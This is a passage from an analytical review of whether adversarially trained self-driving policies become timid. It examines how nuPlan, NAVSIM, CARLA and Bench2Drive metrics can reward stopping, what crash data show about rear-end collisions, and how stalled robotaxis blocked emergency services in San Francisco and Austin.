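where $J_k$ is the car's estimated return under that attack and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Near zero, the system always picks the attack that leaves the car with the lowest return. At a high temperature, its choice is almost random. Policies performed best at 0.1 and worse at both extremes. The researchers suspect that at very low temperatures the attacker overwhelms the policy early in training.

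That would fit the learning failures in the last section, but lower overall performance isn't evidence of timidity. A temperature of 0.1 may also still be close to the worst case. If the estimated returns are in ordinary reward points, an attack that lowers the car's return by one point more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The system would then mix attacks only when they were almost equally damaging.

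The paper's appendix makes a more direct claim about caution. The researchers used ADV-0 to fine-tune two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART, which plan a path a few seconds ahead. In ordinary replayed traffic, both then covered slightly more of their routes and crashed slightly less. But their penalty for deviating from a target speed of 10 metres a second got worse, by 19% for PlanTF and 8% for SMART. The researchers attribute this to the planners choosing more conservative speeds.

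The other figures make that explanation doubtful. In the same table, the planned paths advanced about 16% further for PlanTF and 14% further for SMART over the same two-second horizon. A planner that drove more slowly would advance less. The penalty applies to driving both above and below the target speed, so more varied speeds could explain both results. The changes in the penalty are also smaller than the standard deviations reported with them. These results are at most weak evidence of a trade-off between safety and speed.

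Smoother driving doesn't rule out over-caution either. A separate test used risky or unusual scenes from the Waymo recordings, with surrounding vehicles that reacted to the ego vehicle. Policies trained against ADV-0 had fewer near misses than replay-trained policies and about 40% less jerk on average (1.65 versus 2.78 metres per second cubed). This suggests they weren't repeatedly braking for no reason, but a car that crawls along can also have low jerk. The results for these scenes don't include speed or route completion, so the larger safety margins could come from better anticipation or from hanging back.

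In Nie and colleagues' ordinary scenes, the two slower policies were evidently no smoother than the replay-trained one. Their jerk was slightly higher, though the differences were within one standard deviation. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a mix with about 10% adversarial examples preserved comfort on ordinary driving data. However, its check during training used only 30 scenes, and the adversary didn't learn alongside the planner, so the result is weak evidence about full worst-case training.

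### When the reward causes the caution

Some papers report overly conservative driving that the adversary did not cause. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first rewarded their simulated motorway car for every second that it kept moving. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously, because it received as much reward for crawling as for driving fast. Rewarding it for accelerating or maintaining a high speed fixed the problem.

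Srinivasan and colleagues later trained a new policy against adversarial drivers and compared it with the original over 100 simulated runs in hostile traffic. The new policy earned more reward, and its runs lasted longer. They don't report how fast either policy drove. A slower car may also last longer, so these results could reflect better driving, more caution or both.

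## Which measurements reveal timidity, and which hide it?

A parked car has a perfect collision record if the record counts only crashes the car caused. Collision figures alone therefore can't show that a policy is timid, so researchers also have to measure how much progress the car lost by being cautious. Most published benchmarks combine safety and progress into one score, and a car that never moves scores surprisingly well on some of them.

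### What the common measures pick up

| Measure | Timid behaviour it reveals | Timid behaviour it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | Stopping for good | Any delay that ends before the time limit |
| Progress relative to a human or a reference planner | Slow driving and long waits | Hesitation in scenes where the reference hardly moved either |
| Average speed | Slow driving throughout | A rare refused merge |
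| Time headway | Hanging back from the vehicle in front | Hesitation at merges and junctions |
| Refused gaps | Hesitation at merges and junctions | Slow driving once in lane |
| Hard-brake rate | Sudden braking for no reason | Gentle slowing, or never setting off |
| Jerk | Repeated jabs at the brake | Smooth crawling and standing still |

Averages can hide a delay. If a car waits 30 seconds at a junction for no reason and then drives 10% too fast for five minutes, its average speed is the same as if it had done neither.

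Headway grows without limit as a car comes to a stop, so a few seconds in a queue can dominate the average. The median headway while the car is moving is safer to use. Ignoring vehicles that are far ahead can hide timidity, because many distance limits would have excluded the gaps that *ARC*'s timid policy left.

Refused gaps are the most direct evidence about the car on the slip road. Suppose gaps in the traffic occur at random and last $\mu$ seconds on average, and a car enters only gaps of at least $g$ seconds. Its average wait for one to begin is

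$$W = \mu\left(e^{g/\mu} - 1\right) - g$$

When gaps in traffic average five seconds, a car that needs a six-second gap waits 5.6 seconds, while one that needs a twelve-second gap waits 38 seconds and rejects about ten gaps for each one it takes. Doubling the required gap makes the wait nearly seven times as long, so a modest increase in caution can look like freezing in a short test.

Researchers need to record the length of every gap the car refuses as well as every gap it takes. A car that never merges has no accepted gaps, so an average of accepted gaps leaves it out. None of the benchmark scores below counts refusals. The closest is a merging score in Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes in the CARLA driving simulator. *iPad* (2025) defines it as the average success rate in merging scenarios. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), success means reaching the destination within the time limit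 without a traffic violation, so a failed merge could mean that the car crashed or that it waited too long.

A count of hard brakes also needs context, because braking hard for a child is good driving. An evaluator can check whether the braking was needed by rerunning the scene with the ego vehicle holding its speed and everyone else moving as before. If the vehicle never comes within, say, three seconds of a collision, the braking was probably needless. This works only over a few seconds, because other drivers would soon have reacted differently.

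### The same stationary car under nuPlan and NAVSIM

Suppose a car stopped in its lane never moves, even though the road ahead is clear and nothing is about to hit it. Two benchmarks built from recorded traffic would score it very differently.

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, introduced nuPlan, which uses 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop score, in which the ego vehicle follows its own decisions instead of the recording, is

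$$\text{nuPlan} = N A D M \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4L + 2C}{16}$$

*NAVSIM* (2024) tests policies on a larger scale by asking for one four-second plan per scene and simulating what would happen if the car followed it. Its score is

$$\text{NAVSIM v1} = N A \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

The second version comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, and uses

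$$\text{NAVSIM v2} = N A D S \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2K + 2C + 2E}{16}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

- $N$ is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $A$ for staying on the drivable area, $D$ for driving in the right direction and $S$ for obeying traffic lights.
- $M$ is 0 if the car's progress falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
- $T$ is for keeping a safe time to collision, and $P$ is progress.
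- $L$ is for obeying the speed limit, $K$ for keeping to the lane, and $C$ and $E$ for comfort.

The stationary car gets zero for progress and full marks for everything else except $M$:

| Benchmark | Calculation | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan without the progress condition | 11/16 | 69 |
| nuPlan as published | 0 × 11/16 | 0 |
| NAVSIM v1 | 7/12 | 58 |
| NAVSIM v2, one stage | 11/16 | 69 |
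| NAVSIM v2, both stages | 11/16 × 11/16 | 47 |

In nuPlan, the condition $M$ is key to detecting freezing. *CaRL* (2025) describes it as a check on whether the car is stuck. In the replayed-traffic part of the first nuPlan competition, the winning planner failed this condition in 0.6% of scenarios and the third-placed planner in 7.1%. This failure rate is a useful measure of freezing by itself, but readers who see only the total score would miss it.

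The condition does little about milder timidity. A car that covers a quarter of the human driver's distance can score 77 if that is enough to pass the threshold. A planner that fails completely in 23% of scenarios and drives perfectly in the rest gets the same score. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving and call for measures designed for particular scenarios.

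NAVSIM doesn't favour parking over competent driving either. *NAVSIM* reports scores of 84 for its best learned policies and 95 for the human drivers. Under Knox and colleagues' parking comparison, a policy that otherwise drives perfectly beats the parked car in the first version if it fails in fewer than 42% of scenes. But halving a car's progress lowers its score by only 21 points in the first version and 16 in a single stage of the second, so moderately timid driving is easy to miss.

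### Progress compared with what?

nuPlan divides the car's progress by the human driver's progress in the same scenario. NAVSIM uses a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which searches for the greatest progress that looks safe. Human drivers scored only 87.5% for progress by that standard, so a policy with 80% isn't necessarily hesitant by human standards.

NAVSIM also discards low progress scores if the reference planner would have moved less than five metres, so it doesn't penalise a car for waiting in a queue or at a red light. But a car edging into dense traffic may also move less than five metres in four seconds. A car that stays put in such a scene can therefore score 100, whether the benchmark drops the progress term or gives full credit for it.

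The second version tests each policy in two stages. The first uses a recorded scene, and the second uses computer-generated views from places where the car might have ended up. The benchmark gives more weight to the places closest to where the policy's plan ended, then multiplies the two stages' scores. It also waives a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene.

The stationary car's score of 47 would put it behind only five of the eleven entries in the March 2026 leaderboard published by Cao and colleagues. A real policy probably couldn't get exactly this score, because it would often have to brake from speed in the second stage.

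The same leaderboard shows why a total score can't establish whether a policy is timid. A learned planner called ZTRS scored 48.1 overall, compared with 39.6 for another called RAP, although ZTRS made less progress in the second stage (63.5% versus 86.8%). ZTRS also scored higher for avoiding at-fault collisions (91.1 versus 83.2) and staying on the drivable area (90.4 versus 83.8). Driving more slowly may have made ZTRS safer, or ZTRS may be a better planner that is also slow. High progress alone doesn't indicate good driving, since a baseline that just held its speed and heading made more progress than ZTRS but scored 11.4 overall.

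Researchers were still using both NAVSIM versions in 2026. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports the original score, *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) reports the extended one, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses both, along with Bench2Drive. Researchers also still use nuPlan, for example in *ASSCG* (2026).

Results with the same version number aren't necessarily comparable, because scores can be calculated in one stage or two. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* uses the one-stage calculation for one of its test sets, which Cao and colleagues discourage. The same stationary behaviour could score 69 with the one-stage calculation and 47 with the two-stage one.

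### Stopping early on long CARLA routes

The CARLA leaderboard scores a driving policy on a set of simulated routes. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, so a car that never sets off scores zero. On a long route, though, a car could improve its score by driving part of the way and then stopping.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains the problem. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, every infraction multiplied the score by a factor below 1. For an older version of the leaderboard with the same kind of penalty, *LangProp* (2024) gives a factor of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. In version 2.1, the penalty is instead

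$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 0.7 for hitting a vehicle.

*AdaWM* (2025) gives the length of the newer leaderboard routes as 7 to 10 kilometres. Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route hits another vehicle at the end of each of the first nine kilometres:

| Where the car stops | Collisions | Score with multiplied factors | Score under version 2.1 |
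|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 1 km | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Just before 2 km | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Just before 5 km | 4 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| At the destination | 9 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

Under the older formula, the car scores twelve times as much for stopping just before two kilometres as for finishing. *PaaS* (2023) reports that an earlier CARLA challenge ended a run after the car had been blocked for 180 seconds, and lists being blocked as an infraction. Even if stopping multiplied the score by a further 0.7, the car would still score 8.4 times as much as for finishing.

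If infractions happen at a steady rate of $r$ per kilometre and each multiplies the score by $p$, the score after $x$ kilometres is proportional to $x\,p^{rx}$. It is highest at

$$x^{*} = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(1/p)}$$

With one collision per kilometre and a factor of 0.6, the best stopping point is about two kilometres in, however long the route is. TF++, a leading open driving model, had about 1.65 collisions per kilometre in one of the test towns. At that rate, and with the same factor for every collision, it would be about 1.2 kilometres in.

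*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* notes that earlier published scores on one town for two leading models, TF++ and SimLingo, relied on the flawed formula. Its own tests use the corrected formula and no early-stopping technique.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* directs users of the latest version, 2.1, to a separate guide. Under the corrected formula, a car with a steady infraction rate always gains points by driving on, but it may gain very few. In the table, such a car gains half a point over the second half of the route, while a car with no infractions would gain 50. The new score therefore reveals stopping much more clearly in a good driver than in a bad one.

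Older results need particular care to interpret. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the driving score can fall as a car completes more of its route, even if its infraction rate stays constant, and it reports a normalised score for long routes to avoid this. Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long and contain one dangerous situation each, which reduces this problem, but they are too short to show how a policy behaves over a normal journey.

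### Speed and comfort in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive reports four main figures for its 220 routes: driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort. Efficiency is the car's speed relative to surrounding traffic. The driving score doesn't include it directly, so a change in speed can have little effect on the headline result.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) varies how boldly a single trained model drives without retraining it. When the controller picked the fastest speed it rated safe instead of the median one, efficiency rose from 176 to 253, while the driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5 and the success rate from 49% to 40%. The model drove about 44% faster relative to traffic, which would be hard to infer from the five-point drop in driving score.

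Efficiency scores can also hide long stops. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a model called UniAD was stationary 46% of the time but had an efficiency of 135. If 100 means matching the speed of nearby traffic, that score makes the car appear faster than its neighbours.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a more serious problem with comfort. Bench2Drive splits each drive into one-second segments and counts the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within set limits. A stationary car passes every segment for as long as it stands there. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. Five of them show the pattern:

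| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort score | Comfort per metre | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 | 37 | 46 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39 | 73 | 38 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 32 | 26 | 88 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 23 | 36 | 97 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 8 | 50 | 87 |

Programming errors made the effect worse. The simulator records 20 frames a second, but the code assumed 10, which doubled the measured jerk. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large, so moving cars almost always failed the comfort check. Fixing the errors reduced the correlation between comfort and stationary time to 0.66, but stationary seconds still counted as comfortable.

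The researchers therefore divided each route into 100 equal stretches, usually one or two metres long, and scored each stretch instead of each second. Standing still no longer added to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

Comfort per metre measures the ride better, but it still doesn't measure timidity. Models that drove more slowly relative to traffic, and so had lower efficiency, tended to score higher on comfort. The correlation between comfort and efficiency was −0.69, though eight models are too few to be sure. Also, if a car lurches back and forth within the same two metres for a minute, only one stretch of road counts as uncomfortable.

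Comfort scores barely separate policies in NAVSIM's first version. All the learned policies in its main comparison scored at least 99.8%, as did a baseline that held its speed and heading. Comfort measurements can reveal needless hard braking if researchers report how often and where it happens, but a high overall score may only mean that the car was slow or stationary.

### Crashes that don't count

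nuPlan doesn't penalise the ego vehicle when another vehicle runs into it from behind, or when anything hits it while it is stopped. NAVSIM likewise excuses rear-end collisions and collisions with a stationary ego vehicle. This makes sense in log replay, where recorded vehicles can't brake for a car that slows down.

But these rules also excuse crashes that the policy helped to cause. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes for no reason, at 6 metres per second squared, until it stops. Another vehicle is following 1.5 seconds behind at the same speed. If its driver takes one second to react, they have to brake at about 4.3 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. If they take two seconds, they have to brake at about 10, which is more than most cars can manage.

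nuPlan would treat the resulting crash as the other driver's fault. The ego vehicle might lose its comfort mark, worth 2/16 of the score, and some progress, but its collision score would stay perfect. Whether real followers hit hesitant cars is a question for crash data.

nuPlan's time-to-collision metric misses a vehicle closing in from behind when the ego vehicle has slowed down in its own lane. It checks for objects ahead and crossing traffic, and for vehicles alongside when the ego vehicle is changing lane or in a junction.

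Replayed traffic also makes timidity hard to measure, even when nobody crashes, because recorded drivers can't react to the car being tested. They can't queue behind a slow car, change lanes to get round it or give up waiting for it to move. They arrive when they did in the recording, so the delay that a timid car causes to others never appears. They can't slow down to let it merge either, so refusing to merge in dense replayed traffic may be sensible.

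Reactive traffic partly helps with this. nuPlan offers vehicles that adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them, and NAVSIM's second version also uses them. These vehicles follow the centre of their lanes, so they can queue behind a timid car but can't overtake it. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. nuPlan's vehicles also needed an extra rule to make them slow down earlier for merging traffic, so the number of usable gaps depends partly on that rule.

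### A minimal set of measurements

To tell caution from timidity, researchers can drive the adversarially trained policy and a conventionally trained one on the same routes. The traffic should be ordinary and reactive, and each drive should last long enough for several usable gaps to pass. Five results would then cover most of the failures described so far:

1. **All collisions**, including those from behind, with a note of which vehicle hit which and how hard any following vehicle had to brake.
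2. **Arrivals and delays**, meaning the share of drives that end without either a crash or an arrival, and the journey time of those that arrive.
3. **Space demanded**, meaning the share of gaps refused at each length, and the median headway while moving.
4. **Needless hard brakes** per kilometre.
5. **Speed with and without a hazard**, in pairs of scenes that are otherwise identical.

Headway belongs on the list because *ARC*'s timid policy, which had no merges to refuse and lost little time, could pass the other tests.

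Requiring a minimum score on each measure, instead of adding the scores up, also helps reveal timidity. *nuPlan-R* (2025) does something similar by reporting the share of scenarios in which a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure, including safety, comfort and efficiency. A car that never moves would fail on efficiency, however well it scored on comfort.

If the adversarially trained policy makes less progress but has fewer collisions, the paired scenes help show whether it is cautious in the right places. On the residential street from the first section, researchers could run the same drive with and without the parked van. A cautious car slows for the van and drives normally when the kerb is empty and the view is clear. If a car goes just as slowly in both runs, something other than the van is slowing it down.

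## Is an over-cautious car unsafe in real traffic?

The robotaxis now on public roads aren't known to have been trained against worst-case traffic, and some of their hesitation comes from rules that people wrote. We can therefore learn from them how timid driving affects other people, but not whether worst-case training caused it.

An over-cautious car could hurt someone by braking for no reason and getting hit from behind, crawling or stopping on a fast road, merging badly, or blocking an ambulance. Researchers have crash records from tens of millions of miles of driving to assess the rear-end risk, but very little evidence on merges. The clearest documented harm comes from blocking emergency vehicles, which crash statistics don't count.

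### Why so many of their crashes are hits from behind

In early crash records, automated cars appeared to brake badly. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers 168 crashes involving automated test cars in California between 2015 and 2019, of which 62% were rear-end crashes. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) reports that rear-end crashes made up 59% of crashes in automated mode and 40% in conventional mode. In automated mode, deceleration was also associated with a higher chance that a crash was a rear-end crash.

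Crashes in which people drive into a driverless car can become a larger share of its crashes just because other kinds become rarer. Researchers need crashes per mile to find out whether people hit these cars more often, and Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

The best independent comparison is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. During the years they studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while people often don't report minor crashes at all. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. About 22% passed or might have passed. They then compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024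 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out interstates and freeways:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
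| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

(The two rear-end rows count only crashes between two vehicles.)

Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars, even though these crashes made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of the human drivers'. Waymo had only 13 such crashes, so the true figure could be anything from a 65% reduction to a slight increase, but the data don't suggest that its cars attract more rear-end crashes than human drivers do.

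That doesn't show whether the cars brake too much. By the same figures, Waymo's rate for all other crashes was about 72% below the human rate, so the reduction was smaller for hits from behind than for other crashes. The difference may only reflect how little control a car has over the driver behind it, but unexpected braking could also be cancelling some of the benefit of careful driving. A comparison with human drivers can't rule out that a less hesitant version of the same car would be hit even less often.

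Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids the need for the missing mileage data by comparing only the mix of crashes, so the analysis can include every operator. Among rear-end crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The method uses the number of times a car is hit as a measure of how much it is on the road. If abrupt braking makes a car more likely to be hit, this denominator grows and the car's driving looks better than it is.

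Jang acknowledges this problem and checks for it by looking at whether the cars were moving at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias. This isn't a strong test of needless braking, because a car that brakes sharply in moving traffic may still be rolling when the next driver hits it, and would then count as moving.

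### Fault and cause

Needless braking can help cause a rear-end crash even when the following driver is legally at fault. Insurers and courts usually blame that driver for not leaving enough room to stop, which is a sensible way to decide who pays. Whether the braking also caused the crash depends on whether the crash would have happened if the car in front had braked only when it needed to.

Teoh and colleagues recorded something close to this distinction. Among 53 rear-end crashes involving all the companies' automated vehicles, with and without a human supervisor, the automated vehicle struck another vehicle in three. But the researchers judged it to be the primary or possible primary contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the automated vehicle may have been the main cause even though it didn't strike another vehicle. The coding doesn't record what it did, so these aren't necessarily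 cases of timid braking. The count of seven also excludes crashes to which the automated vehicle contributed less than the other driver.

This makes liability claims a poor way to detect over-caution. Jang mentions a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) that found large reductions in third-party insurance claims for Waymo. But if a car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it and pays, the car's insurer may never receive a claim. Benchmarks that excuse being hit from behind can miss over-caution in the same way.

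NHTSA has treated needless braking as a possible defect regardless of who would be liable. In December 2022 it began investigating whether cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, braked too hard or became immobilised. It knew of three crashes in which another road user approached a Cruise car fast from behind, the car braked hard in response, and the road user ran into it. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled its cars to update the software.

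Earlier in 2022, NHTSA had also begun investigating about 416,000 Teslas with driver assistance after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. At that point it knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem. Complaints don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many drivers experienced the braking without reporting it, but these revealed a behaviour that hadn't appeared in crash figures.

Hard braking can also injure people without a collision. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists injuries to Waymo's test drivers and safety operators from sudden braking. The entry is a machine-generated summary of a news article, so it is weak evidence that these injuries happened, and it doesn't show how common they are.

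### When a bump from behind is a fair price

A defender of cautious cars can accept that some of their braking causes minor crashes and still think the caution is justified. The car has to start braking before its sensors can confirm whether a shape behind a parked van is a child. If it always waits for confirmation, it will sometimes brake too late.

Suppose a car brakes hard 1,000 times for something that might be a child, and in one of those cases it would otherwise have hit a real child. If another driver runs into the back of the car once in every 200 hard brakes, the policy causes five minor rear-end collisions and saves one child. On a 20 mph street, most people would readily accept that.

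The same policy may be a bad one on a motorway. If only one hard brake in 20,000 is for a real hazard, the car causes 100 rear-end crashes for each serious crash it prevents. These rear-end crashes are also worse than at lower speeds, because a collision at three times the closing speed involves nine times the energy. So the argument can't justify the same level of caution everywhere, or timid braking that was never going to prevent anything.

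The available comparisons suggest that today's driverless cars gain a lot of safety from their caution, whatever its drawbacks. In Teoh and colleagues' data, side-on and angled crashes, which tend to be more serious than bumps from behind, were 61% less frequent than for human drivers. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The studies overlap in the Waymo crashes they use, so they aren't three independent confirmations, but they compare those crashes with human driving in different ways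 and largely agree.

The injury figures need some discounting because nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody in them, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang looked at the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all operators and found that someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. An empty car that brakes needlessly still puts the people behind it at risk.

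An overall reduction in crashes doesn't show that caution was responsible. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, looking at their phones or falling asleep, and Waymo's software has none of these problems. That difference could account for the cars' whole safety advantage, and hesitation could slightly reduce it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare more and less cautious versions of the same software on the same streets, and no operator has published such a comparison.

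### Slow cars, stopped cars and failed merges on fast roads

The idea that a slow driver is as dangerous as a fast one goes back to David Solomon's 1964 study of rural highways for the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon compared the estimated speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes with the speeds of ordinary traffic. Crash involvement was lowest for drivers going slightly faster than average and rose steeply at slower and faster speeds. People have used this U-shaped curve ever since to argue that differences in speed, rather than speed itself, cause deaths.

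Later studies cast doubt on the slow half of Solomon's curve. Many of his "slow" vehicles were probably slowing down or stopping to turn, and West and Dunn (1971) found that excluding turning vehicles removed much of the extra risk at low speeds. White and Nelson (1970) showed that errors in estimating drivers' speeds before a crash could produce a U-shape by themselves. In South Australia, Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001) reconstructed crashes on rural roads and compared the cars' speeds with those of other cars passing the same places. Cars travelling slower than average had a lower risk of a crash involving injury.

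The Australian researchers looked only at cars that were travelling freely, so their result applies to a driver who chooses to drive at 80 km/h where most people do 90. It is little evidence about a car that stops in a live lane. Suppose a driver at 30 metres a second takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To avoid hitting a car ahead that is doing 15 metres a second, the driver has to notice it from about 39 metres away. If the car has stopped, the distance is about 109 metres. A driver who notices the stopped car at 80 metres hits it at about 20 metres a second, or 45 mph.

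Hesitating on a slip road creates a related danger, because the car loses the speed it needs for the next gap. If it joins at 20 metres a second and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, traffic coming up behind at 30 metres a second gains about 17 metres on it before their speeds match. If it joins from a standstill, that traffic gains 150 metres. A car that refuses a gap while rolling and then stops therefore needs a much longer gap to join safely, and the manoeuvre becomes more dangerous if it eventually accepts one that is too short.

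These are calculations, though, and we can't confirm them from the crash records. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use limited-access roads during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, and nearly half of their crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Good results on those roads are very weak evidence of how safely a timid car would join a motorway.

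City crash data contain one hint that standing still can contribute to crashes. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. For crashes in which one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Other drivers may have been squeezing past cars that had stopped awkwardly. But robotaxis also stop often at the kerb to pick people up, and some of the stationary cars may have stopped in time to make the impact milder.

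### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that the requests backed up, and cars sat in the road waiting for an answer. The company says it adopted these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small.

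*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. Some news reports wrongly described these as 1,500 stranded cars. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself.

A simple model shows how short checks by remote operators can cause a blockage when there are too few operators. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo says it has 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. If all 70 were helping the 829 cars in San Francisco, and each car needed a one-minute check after every five minutes of driving, the operators could answer 70 requests a minute, the number that 350 moving cars produce. The other 479 cars would be stopped at any given moment, each for nearly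 seven minutes. With enough operators, only about 138 would be stopped. The real rate of requests isn't public, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

A human driver who hesitates at a dark junction delays a few people, but a fleet's cars share software, so they tend to hesitate together when something unusual happens across a city. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Those cars hesitated because of a deliberate rule, but cars that had learned to freeze would have the same problem.

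SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was stuck for 41 minutes. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. Suspending the service stops new journeys but doesn't clear cars already standing in a junction.

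Three incidents directly affected the fire department:

- Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, to make room for the units behind them.
- A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car completely blocked a street and held up a unit going to a working fire. A dispatcher who rang Waymo about it was still on hold eight minutes later.

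Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening, and the calls took more than two and a half hours in total. One lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, so the dispatchers needed that time for other people.

The power cut itself caused some of the disruption by jamming the streets, and SFMTA warns that its effects are hard to separate from Waymo's. SFMTA staff were also too busy to record everything, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. Waymo told KQED that first responders had moved its cars by hand in two instances, but the city has records of at least four.

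The combined caution of hundreds of cars made an ambulance 40 minutes late that evening. The evening might still have looked like a success if judged by collisions alone. Waymo said its cars had crossed the dark junctions without incident, and a car waiting for permission to move is unlikely to hit anyone.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines in 2026

Waymo said it had updated its cars to handle power cuts more decisively, but emergency services kept encountering stopped robotaxis even when there was no power cut. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to the Austin Chronicle, an ambulance commander told the city council's committees that the crew had to take another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had already documented 230 issues with self-driving cars, although it described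 accidents as rare.

The following month, WIRED published officials' comments to NHTSA in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said that Waymo's cars were now frequently blocking access to fire stations, and that "their default is to freeze". These officials see the cars at their worst, and they gave no count of the emergency vehicles that got past without trouble. Their impressions still deserve weight because the same people had seen the cars behave better in earlier years.

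This kind of obstruction has happened before. San Francisco officials complained in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that Cruise didn't disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. The city's records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders and told them to make fixing it a priority. Only part of that pattern is over-caution. The letter describes cars that blocked ambulances, but also cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, and making those cars bolder could make them behave worse. In many of these cases, the underlying fault may be that the software doesn't understand the scene, so it either stops in a bad place or keeps driving when it shouldn't.

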